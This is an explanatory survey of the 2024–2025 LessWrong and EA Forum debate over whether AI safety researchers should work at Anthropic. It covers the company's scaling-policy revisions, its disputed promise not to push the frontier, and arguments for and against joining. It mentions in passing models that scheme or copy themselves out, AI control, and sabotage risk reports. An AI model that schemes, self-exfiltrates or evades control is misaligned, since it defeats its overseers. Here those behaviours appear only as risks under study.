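# The LessWrong debate over whether safety researchers should work at Anthropic, 2024 to 2025

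## What was the argument about, and how did it begin?

In 2024 and 2025, writers on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), argued over whether people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence should work at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, promising to take safety seriously. It is also a frontier AI company, meaning that it trains models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Some writers thought it was the best place for a worried researcher to work, while others thought that capable people who joined were bringing the catastrophe nearer.

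Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. The EA Forum opened in 2014 with the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to its own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good, and many choose their careers on that basis, so posts about where to work are common there. The two sites' readerships overlap. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents called themselves effective altruists, and authors often post the same essay on both sites.

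LessWrong and Anthropic also shared funders. By July 2022, three grantmakers had given more than $5 million to LessWrong and the nonprofit that runs it, Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the EA Forum's entry *LessWrong*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave over $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. These grantmakers got most of their money from Jaan Tallinn, from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Tallinn, FTX and Moskovitz all invested in Anthropic, according to Billy Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic's critics on the forums often belonged to the community that had helped to fund and staff the company.

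### Anthropic's founding argument

In late 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned along with six senior colleagues. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Amodei told Perrigo that he and his co-founders trusted one another to act for the right reasons, but he would not say whether he had distrusted the people who stayed at OpenAI.

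Anthropic's staff liked to describe the founders as OpenAI's former safety and policy leaders, but this description was incomplete. A commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* (2023), a LessWrong post by a writer named Miranda, cited Dario Amodei's LinkedIn profile, which showed that he ran OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then directed its research and led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3.

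The new company was a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated mission against returns to investors. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to be independent of investors, elects part of the board. When Perrigo wrote in mid-2024, the trust elected one in five directors and was due to elect three in five by that November.

Defenders and critics both go back to *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic posted on 8 March 2023, for the reasoning behind all this. Anthropic's argument began with the computation that went into the largest models, which was growing about tenfold a year. Several founders had helped develop scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its size, data and computation grow. Anthropic expected roughly another thousandfold increase in computation over five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more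 than 10%.

Anthropic also said that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. People supervising a system more competent than themselves would be in the position of a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Fast progress could also worsen race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and take more risk because its rivals might get ahead.

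Anthropic then argued that safety research has to be experimental and that the experiments need frontier models. It said the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. Researchers also need to see how well a method holds up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic thought renting access to someone else's model would not be enough, because research on a model's internals and training requires developing the model in-house.

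The case for taking a job at Anthropic relies heavily on this step, since it implies that some safety work is possible only inside a frontier AI company. One reader of Miranda's post did not accept it. The reader agreed that experimenting with real systems was a good way to learn, but had never seen a list of behaviours that appear only in large models and matter enough to justify the risk of building those models. Miranda suggested Constitutional AI as an example and asked for someone better informed to confirm it.

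Anthropic conceded that research of this kind might speed up the technology it was meant to make safe, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company gave no rule for balancing these risks, but it did describe its own practice. It generally did not publish capabilities work, meaning research mainly aimed at making models more able. It had trained the first Claude in 2022 and used it only for research until the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed. Amodei told Perrigo that he had held Claude back to avoid triggering a race, but one began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after his decision.

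Anthropic also said it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on which safeguards must be in place as its models grow more capable. The RSP has numbered tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), that tie levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2.

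Anthropic said that what it should do next depends on how hard safety proves to be. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, it can speed up the benefits of AI and work on misuse and economic disruption. If catastrophe is possible but preventable with a lot of work, it should find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. If the problem is essentially insoluble, it should gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they can prevent anyone from building such systems. Anthropic warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. It said it should therefore act as though it might be in the worst case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, a standard to which critics later held it.

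The case for founding Anthropic also involves its effect on rivals. Amodei describes a "race to the top," in which a careful company that succeeds commercially puts pressure on its competitors to be careful too. He told Perrigo that he hoped the RSP would draw similar commitments from other companies and eventually inspire binding regulation. By mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies, which is some evidence of imitation. But all these policies were voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that they could easily give way to the profit motive. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical essay on LessWrong, grants that competition makes companies fix faults that upset customers, such as unreliable answers. But customers cannot complain about a danger they have not encountered, so this pressure may do little about catastrophic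 risks.

In *Anthropic*, a public note on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because he saw no discussion of incentives in it. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all stand to gain from going faster, so any claim that they would resist needed a defence. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety research.

An April Fools' post on the EA Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, made a joke of the same worry. In a serious tone, it proposed that worried employees quit and found a safer company, as Anthropic's founders had done, and insisted that nobody had ever suggested this. The new company would have a nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive and a big technology company to supply the computers. OpenAI was organised in roughly this way when Anthropic's founders left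 it.

### Early posts on joining

In January 2023, Evan Hubinger announced that he was leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to do safety work at Anthropic. MIRI is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and it was best known for theoretical research. Safety work here means work aimed mainly at preventing harm from AI. It includes alignment research, which is research on how to make models do what their designers intend.

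Hubinger wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023) that his main reason was to be closer to the models. He thought language models were "getting quite scary" and expected both his theory and his experiments to improve if he worked near them. He admired Anthropic's safety research, and he took its habit of keeping capabilities work unpublished as a costly signal, which is informative because the company gives something up to send it. But he also wrote that Anthropic was undoubtedly improving its models and that this "absolutely has negative externalities", such as more competition between companies.

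Hubinger accepted the trade partly because he was pessimistic about AI. He argued that high-variance bets can make a lot of sense for someone who already thinks the risk of extinction is high, and building cutting-edge models to study them and influence other developers is such a bet. The reasoning is sound if a failed bet leaves the world about where it was, but weaker if the bet speeds up the race and so worsens the odds for everyone trying something else. Hubinger called the strategy reasonable but said he was "quite uncertain". He later became Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, and in a subsequent comment he called the company "very good" while reminding readers that he worked there.

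Miranda was a possible recruit to Anthropic's operations team and interviewed people inside and outside the company. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* lists the premises on which the company's plan depends. There must be no obviously better route to alignment, and experiments on current models must be the best way to learn. Advanced AI must develop from today's deep learning, and enough of its behaviour must already be visible to study. The gain in safety must outweigh the harm from faster progress. Anthropic must also be willing to give up profit, brilliant recruits or its investors' goodwill when safety requires it, and able to change course if the plan stops making sense. What Miranda learned about the culture was consistent with a company that would change its whole direction if staff made credible arguments against advancing capabilities. But nobody had yet tested this, and people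 who choose to work at Anthropic tend to accept the premises already, so Miranda found it hard to be sure what would happen.

Early in 2024, Remmelt Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, argued against safety researchers joining any of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) He argued that safety researchers cannot invent ways of containing models as fast as their colleagues make those models more complex and connect them to more of the world. He also argued that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that findings about dangerous abilities can inspire people to build them. In his view, managers under competitive pressure can order employees to do research they never signed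 up for. He added that visible safety work helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win over consumers, which he called safety-washing.

The post is short and does not support all of its claims. Remmelt's only evidence that managers reassign safety researchers was a rumour about Google DeepMind, which he had heard through intermediaries and said he could not confirm.

One commenter argued from marginal impact, the difference one extra person makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a safety-minded candidate turns the job down, the commenter wrote, a less skilled and less careful person takes it, and the safety-washing continues. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because people in them may see more of what the company is building, and colleagues find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone whose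 whole job is safety. Remmelt had already answered a similar point elsewhere. He wrote that treating the choice as an individual one was too narrow, because if a whole community and its career advisers stopped endorsing these companies, many more people would see a need to restrict them.

### What happened in 2024 and 2025

Most of the arguments were therefore in circulation by early 2024. A series of events then gave people reasons to go back to them.

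- 4 March 2024: Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model at the time. Forum writers began to dispute whether the company had promised not to push the frontier, that is, not to release a model more capable than any competitor had released.
- 30 April 2024: Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), launched an unfunded website on which he scored frontier AI companies' safety practices.
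- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, left the company. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.
- July 2024: A dispute broke out over the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, rooted in effective altruism, that gives career advice.
- October 2024: Anthropic revised the RSP. It did so again in May 2025.
- June 2025: Joe Rogero, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), wrote that his answer on working at a frontier AI company was always "No", safety roles included.
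- September 2025: Remmelt returned with *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), a longer attack that started from their work on GPT at OpenAI.
- 3 November 2025: Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), explained his move from the grantmaker to the company. He uses the term "capability restraint" for efforts to slow or halt frontier AI development, ideally by enforced agreement.
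- November 2025: Mikhail Samin argued that employees and applicants should regard Anthropic as a normal frontier AI company racing on capabilities.

### Four questions that the threads ran together

People in these threads often talked past one another because they were answering different questions.

Some were asking whether Anthropic as a whole makes the world better or worse. The answer depends largely on how the rest of the industry reacts. Miranda relayed an argument that OpenAI already meant to go as fast as it could, so a new rival would not speed it up and might even draw away some of its investors and customers. Miranda also noted the opposing worry that another impressive company would make investors more excited about AI in general.

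Whether one person's work at Anthropic is net positive depends on their marginal impact, so the answer may differ from the answer for the company as a whole. A harmful company may do less harm with a particular employee than without them. A net positive job also need not be the best one available. The commenter who defended joining Anthropic in Remmelt's thread added that getting funding for safety research elsewhere was probably even better.

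The answer may also depend on the role. One commenter under Miranda's post said that someone who thinks advancing capabilities is net negative might still want an alignment job at Anthropic. Others replied that applicants should look beyond the job title and ask whether they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, and whether the company might press them into different work once it was paying their salary. The boundary is blurry in Anthropic's own description of its research, which places "alignment capabilities" between capabilities research and "alignment science". Alignment science checks whether models are really aligned, while alignment capabilities are new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, belongs to the middle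 group. It also makes chatbots easier to sell. Anthropic believes it was safety research, but people in the field have long argued over this.

Career advisers face a different decision from individual researchers because they address thousands of readers whose skills and alternatives they do not know. Their recommendations can help a company hire and also improve its reputation. A person can therefore think that a particular researcher should accept Anthropic's offer and still object when 80,000 Hours advertises the job.

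## Did Anthropic keep to what it had told safety researchers?

Much of the case for joining Anthropic depends on what the company would do in a future emergency, and applicants can judge that only from its past actions. Forum writers focused most on a promise Dario Amodei may have made in private and a written policy Anthropic has revised several times.

### The promise not to push the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Ray Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, saw Moskovitz's statement before it disappeared from the web and told other readers about it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern then described a similar conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier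 for safety research, but release only second-best models and wait for someone else to release a better one before catching up. Gwern thought the first two Claude models fitted this plan, since Claude 2 was much weaker than GPT-4.

Mikhail Samin later added a third name, Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, but did not say how he knew. All three accounts are recollections of private conversations. Samin was unsure whether Gwern had heard a commitment or only a description of a strategy.

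Amodei and Anthropic's public statements were softer. On a podcast in March 2023, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations' models, and that safety work needed models reasonably close to the state of the art. He was giving a view about what companies should do and made no promise about releases. One commenter complained that critics had made far too much of a single line in a blog post, in which Anthropic said it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". Anthropic could have that wish and still decide it had to advance them.

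In March 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks, and described the release as pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities. Samin lists several later releases, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, that Anthropic also described as advancing the frontier. If Anthropic did promise not to advance the frontier, it broke that promise in 2024 and again with the later releases.

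Employees told Arnold that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment, and that holding back had been more like "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". Arnold let the conversation move on and later regretted it. He listed several possible explanations: the listeners read too much into what Amodei said, Amodei expressed himself badly, he changed his mind, he chose vague words that would reassure an important backer, he lied, or he was fooling himself. Arnold thought outsiders did not need to settle which was true. He believed that unless the listeners were simply at fault, people should trust Amodei's other reassurances less. He considered even an honest muddle serious when someone is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

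The evidence that the strategy changed is better. In a comment in March 2024, Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, described the company's approach as writing RSP commitments that prevent catastrophic risk, then scaling and deploying within them. This had replaced an earlier approach of thinking carefully about when to release. One critic replied that nobody had explained the shift. The critic had read the RSP as a promise that any scaling Anthropic did would be responsible, which was compatible with staying behind the frontier. The critic argued that if the earlier stance was too vague to bind the company, Anthropic should not have been able to use it to raise money and recruit people.

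Writing in November 2025 about his own move to Anthropic, Carlsmith distinguishes a broken promise from a sincere reluctance that the company later overcame. The public record fits sincere reluctance well, since Anthropic held the first Claude back and its next models trailed GPT-4. The evidence for a promise is weaker, although it comes from people who had good reason to listen closely. The distinction may matter less to an applicant than to someone judging Amodei's honesty, because either way the restraint Gwern heard about in October 2022 was gone within a year and a half.

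### What Anthropic removed from its scaling policy

The RSP is a better test, since anyone can compare its versions. Samin dates the first one to October 2023, but it took effect on 19 September. He quotes two of its pledges word for word.

Anthropic (2023) promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. This matters because a company that has committed its money to the next model may be unable to afford to stop. According to Samin, the pledge is missing from every later version of the policy, and no changelog mentions its removal. The entry for the October 2024 rewrite on Anthropic's page of policy updates doesn't mention the removal either. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it repeated that it would not train or deploy models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it had dropped the promise to stay financially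 able to follow that rule.

Anthropic's other pledge, made in 2023, was to define each higher safety level before reaching the one below it, since it could not yet describe those levels in detail. It would set out what counts as an ASL-4 ability, and how to test for warning signs of it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The order matters because a company that writes the test after building the model can choose whatever threshold suits it.

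Samin says Anthropic also dropped this pledge in October 2024 without announcing it. Anthropic first acknowledged the change in March 2025, in the changelog at the back of version 2.1, which said it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. By Samin's account, the changelog also misdated the removal by presenting it as a change from version 2.0, which had already left the pledge out. The summary on Anthropic's updates page described version 2.1 as minor clarifications and did not mention the pledge. It did list new capability thresholds, such as a distinction between automating entry-level AI research and dramatically speeding up the whole field. These thresholds partly serve the same purpose as the pledge because they describe dangerous abilities in advance, but they are not tests.

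Anthropic was more forthcoming about smaller matters. In the October 2024 entry, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the old policy. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of others, which could make a model look less capable than it is. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

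Readers found other differences between the 2023 and 2024 policies. The 2023 policy used *containment* to cover both the theft of a model and a model escaping by itself during internal use. According to the comparison *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the 2024 version covers only security against theft and does not discuss models that scheme or copy themselves out.

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised that before any update to the policy took effect, it would consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, get its board's approval and note the change in the document. Anthropic was free to drop the two pledges by following these steps. But if Samin is right about the changelogs, it dropped them without noting the change, which is the nearest thing in the record to a breach of the policy's terms.

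The third disputed change came on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic did announce it. ASL-3 requires a company to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Until then the standard had not required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, including those not working for a state. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections.

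Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the next day. He welcomed the protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how a safety policy should work. As he read the change, Anthropic no longer had to be robust against theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic had not explained that phrase or said how many employees it covered. Greenblatt guessed that it covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. If so, the exemption could be wide.

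The timing looks bad and shows that Anthropic could adjust a requirement just before it took effect, though it does not show that the new standard was unsafe. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that employees, and probably Amodei, sincerely believed in the RSP, but called it mostly toothless. The commenter wrote that any subjective question would come down to what Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, found reasonable, but did not expect Anthropic to clearly violate the policy's procedures. Another commenter questioned whether the integrity of Anthropic's people could withstand the pressures of a trillion-dollar industry, but not the integrity itself.

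### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic changed the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Its commitments about competitors are in an appendix.

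The new policy still binds Anthropic in some respects. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of its technical staff, said he would count it as a serious violation if the company broke its promises to pause and to keep up safety measures when it is in the lead, or if it went ahead with a model on a "marginal-risk justification" without the approval of the board and the Trust. Such a justification rests on how much danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

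In 2023 Anthropic had rejected a closely related argument, writing that it would not use other companies' dangerous models to justify its own, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It said it might substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By 2026 ordinary competition was enough to change Anthropic's obligations. The shift had begun by May 2025, when the policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if other developers were taking worse precautions, according to the participant who had called it toothless.

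After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. Any company can choose to pause, though, and the 2023 policy mattered to safety researchers because it required Anthropic to do so in some circumstances.

Hatfield-Dodds rejected the charge that Anthropic had gone back on its word, arguing that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He also denied that the company had dropped the old rules because they had become expensive. He argued that following version 2 of the policy would not have led to good outcomes. Governments had done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made almost no safety commitments, so he said others would carry on if Anthropic stopped.

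That may be right about policy, and a company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes. But it was already obvious in 2023 that rivals might not stop, and Anthropic made the stronger promise anyway. A researcher who joined because of that promise has since seen Anthropic give it up at about the time keeping it might have required a real sacrifice.

Anthropic has kept some of its newer commitments. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a report on the risk of sabotage for each future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, explaining that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a key threshold for automated AI research had been reached.

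### Outside scrutiny and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Zach Stein-Perlman tried to do this kind of checking systematically with his scorecards on AI Lab Watch. He had doubts about his numbers and stopped updating the site in September 2025. Such a scorecard compares a company with its rivals and with its author's idea of good practice, so the top-ranked company could still have broken its promises, and one that had promised little could score badly despite keeping them all.

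Anthropic had presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on its investors but had not published the agreement that governs it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman asked the company to publish the agreement, explain how the Trust or its powers could change, and say whether the Trust had elected any directors. He worried that the board and shareholders might have enough power over the Trust to make it useless. He did not claim that a stronger Trust would necessarily be better.

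A defender of Anthropic argued in another thread that the Trust's special shares entitle it to appoint a majority of the board. The defender added that nobody could change this without the Trust's consent, except through some extremely difficult amendments. The Trust also receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Samin was not satisfied, and suggested that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the Trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. He had also found no evidence that one of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, cared notably about catastrophic risk.

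Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the Trust must approve the reviewers.

In a message about taking money from Gulf states, quoted by WIRED, Amodei conceded that formal powers may not be enough to resist investors. He wrote that the prospect of further investment could give such backers "some soft power", though he thought Anthropic could accept whatever money it could get without conditions and then hold firm.

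### Samin's charges and the replies

On 28 November 2025, Samin gathered most of these complaints into a long LessWrong post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He urged employees to question the leadership and asked applicants for non-safety roles to consider whether the company was what it claimed to be. He conceded that other frontier AI companies were even worse.

His charge about non-disparagement agreements is the best supported. Anthropic had offered some departing employees severance terms that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made the practice public in July 2024, two months after a scandal over similar agreements at OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company was removing the terms, would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns, and regretted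 that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie. Neel Nanda confirmed that the agreement he had signed was "very explicit" about secrecy and that Anthropic had since released him from it.

The case against Anthropic's lobbying is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. It wanted the state to penalise companies for catastrophes they caused or were about to cause, instead of enforcing standards beforehand. Arnold found this position hard to interpret charitably, because Anthropic argued both that the state should not regulate safety plans, since nobody yet knew how to write a good one, and that a company's liability should depend on how good its plan had been. Anthropic's final letter was mildly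 favourable to the amended bill, though Samin points out that the company never formally declared support.

In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads Anthropic's policy work, warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to multi-million-dollar fines. The bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computation, and its author, Alex Bores, publicly called Clark's statement misleading. Citing unnamed sources, Samin also wrote that Clark had pressed a congressman to override state AI laws and that Anthropic's representatives had privately opposed mandatory scaling policies in Europe. One commenter pointed out that the congressman might already have been planning a law to override state AI laws when Clark spoke to him.

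Samin also judged Anthropic against its 2023 statement that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. He asked what findings would lead it to call for a halt and found no public answer. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. But in 2023 Anthropic had said it needed evidence of safety, which is different from seeing no evidence of danger.

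Samin also argued more broadly that honest learning should sometimes have made Anthropic more cautious, but its leaders kept changing their minds in the convenient direction. The pattern is suggestive, but not every revision fits it. Anthropic added thresholds in 2025 and strengthened the Trust's role in 2026. An honest company might also revise its plans in the same direction several times if the news about governments and rivals was consistently bad, as Hatfield-Dodds believed.

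Samin opened the original post with what looked like a direct quotation from an Anthropic employee, saying that the company meant to stay near the front but not at it. The words were Arnold's summary of a conversation he remembered. After a reader pointed this out, Samin removed the quotation and apologised.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the post contained evidence of "various shady things" that somebody should collect in one place. But he advised people to treat it as a compilation of links and to discard most of the narrative, which he expected to be uncharitable. He thought "untrustworthy" was too crude a word unless Samin said what standard he was using and how other companies measured up to it. He singled out the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI, saying readers could not tell whether Samin knew how each company divided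 its staff, computing power and executives' time or had simply noticed that both sold products. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

Another commenter answered that applicants needed to know whether Anthropic would keep its commitments when it had an incentive not to, and that motives and tone did not matter. The policy texts and the secrecy clauses are useful evidence on that question even to someone who rejects Samin's account of Anthropic's motives.

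Hatfield-Dodds disputed more of the facts. He wrote that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions, that several of Samin's citations came from people he knew to have lied about Anthropic, and that many more were "adversarially construed". Readers could not check the private information, and one replied that without it Hatfield-Dodds was in effect asking them to defer to his judgement. On SB 1047, he said it was false that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill or that it had behaved better than its competitors only because of pressure from its own staff. He called the charge that it had watered the bill down "complicated", because Anthropic had wanted a weaker bill that could become law. The governor vetoed the bill. Hatfield-Dodds also said he kept a written list of events that would make him resign in protest. The list is some evidence of his own commitment,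 but it works as a check on the company only if he would find out when the leadership had done something on it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not think it made much sense to trust or distrust a company made up of so many people. But he thought that most of Anthropic's staff trusted their leaders too much, and that taking them at their word made employees worse at understanding AI risk. He said the leaders had been either dishonest about the frontier promise or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. He still thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, and that the world would probably be worse off if employees had resisted it more.

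Shlegeris was more troubled by a difference in views that honesty would not resolve, which is that Anthropic's leaders worry much less than he does that AI systems will turn out to be badly misaligned. He expects the evidence on this to be ambiguous, and thinks they would then be much more likely than he would to go ahead and build more powerful models.

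## Does a safety researcher who joins Anthropic reduce the risk?

Joe Carlsmith shares Shlegeris's worry. He thinks he is substantially more concerned about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, but he took a job there anyway. He left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 after nearly seven years, much of which he spent writing about how advanced AI might go wrong. He was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design Claude's character and its "model spec", the document that sets out how the model should behave. His post about the move is the debate's fullest defence of joining Anthropic, though in it he concedes a great deal to the other side.

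### Carlsmith's case

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably net positive, because a frontier AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can set good norms for the industry, publish alignment research on frontier models, show people alarming behaviour in its own systems, and argue for regulation or a pause. It could also use its models for automated alignment research at the right moment. He judges that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to race dynamics, and he feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

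He admits that the comparison can mislead because it also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business. This second caveat weakens the premise quite a lot. A rich company can easily afford to publish research, but the actions that would matter most in an emergency, such as stopping work on a profitable model, are expensive.

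Carlsmith argues that a particular person's work at Anthropic could be good even if the company did more harm than good overall. He says employees should expect by default to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, but some people's work has other effects large enough to outweigh this. He mentions Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic. Some moral views forbid working for a harmful institution even when the results are good. Carlsmith's only response to these views is a fairly strong intuition that people like Hubinger and Perez are acting rightly.

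Other critics think people worried about AI risk should concentrate on capability restraint, and should do it from outside the companies they want to restrain. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that many plans for a pause are meant to gain time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make powerful systems safe. He adds that insiders can promote restraint too, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

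He also raises the objection to his own job that a better spec would not help much if most of the danger comes from models that disobey their spec. He answers that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following bad instructions, as in the story of King Midas, and that a spec's contents may affect how easily a company can train a model to obey it.

Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He says no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the best available plan is to get lucky or have weaker AIs solve the problem. He does not think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the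 risk, so the only acceptable reason he sees for building superintelligence is that someone else would otherwise build it. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try.

He still doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, because some of its rivals say they will continue whatever anyone else does. He thinks it may need to drop out of the race at some point, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked when that would be and quoted Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky had said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would move governments and competitors or merely invite ridicule. Shlegeris expects a less clear case, so Karnofsky's test would leave the decision to a political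 judgement made under commercial pressure.

One EA Forum commenter wrote that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The first commenter argued, more persuasively, that Carlsmith might achieve more as a diplomat, lobbyist or public advocate for a treaty. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. His post makes a reasonable case that joining can be good, but without that explanation readers cannot check whether it was his best option.

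### Rogero's answer

Joe Rogero told software engineers in June 2025 that helping frontier capabilities research was likely to be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". He was less worried than Remmelt that managers would move safety researchers onto capabilities work. He thought most safety work at these companies already helps them keep scaling, or gives them an excuse to, without addressing the hard parts of alignment. For instance, engineers can try to raise a model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities, and a better understanding of its internals may suggest ways to make it more efficient.

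The usual reason for joining despite this is access to frontier models. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, Bilal, a researcher who was about to join a frontier AI company's safety team, writes that insiders get computing power and unreleased models, and can more directly get their ideas into the systems that matter. An outsider has to hope that someone at the company reads the work, likes it and acts on it, and there may not be time for that. An outsider could also invent defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but could not install them in Claude. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, he listed among his achievements there such defences and "actually putting those defences into production", Gizmodo reported.

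Rogero credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark research, but thought their alignment work was too limited and had come too late. He also warned that employees might be unable to take an important discovery with them when they left. A commenter asked how a company could adopt outside research if it employed nobody who understood it. Rogero answered that capabilities staff could follow a good published manual, and that Anthropic could not delay a model for long even if its alignment researchers advised it to.

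The advantage of access also varies by subject. Bilal notes that most of the promising research programmes began elsewhere. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. One commenter who had worked inside a company said its infrastructure mainly helps with bigger experiments and can make small ones more tiresome. Another replied that insiders can also run more small experiments because each researcher gets so much computing power.

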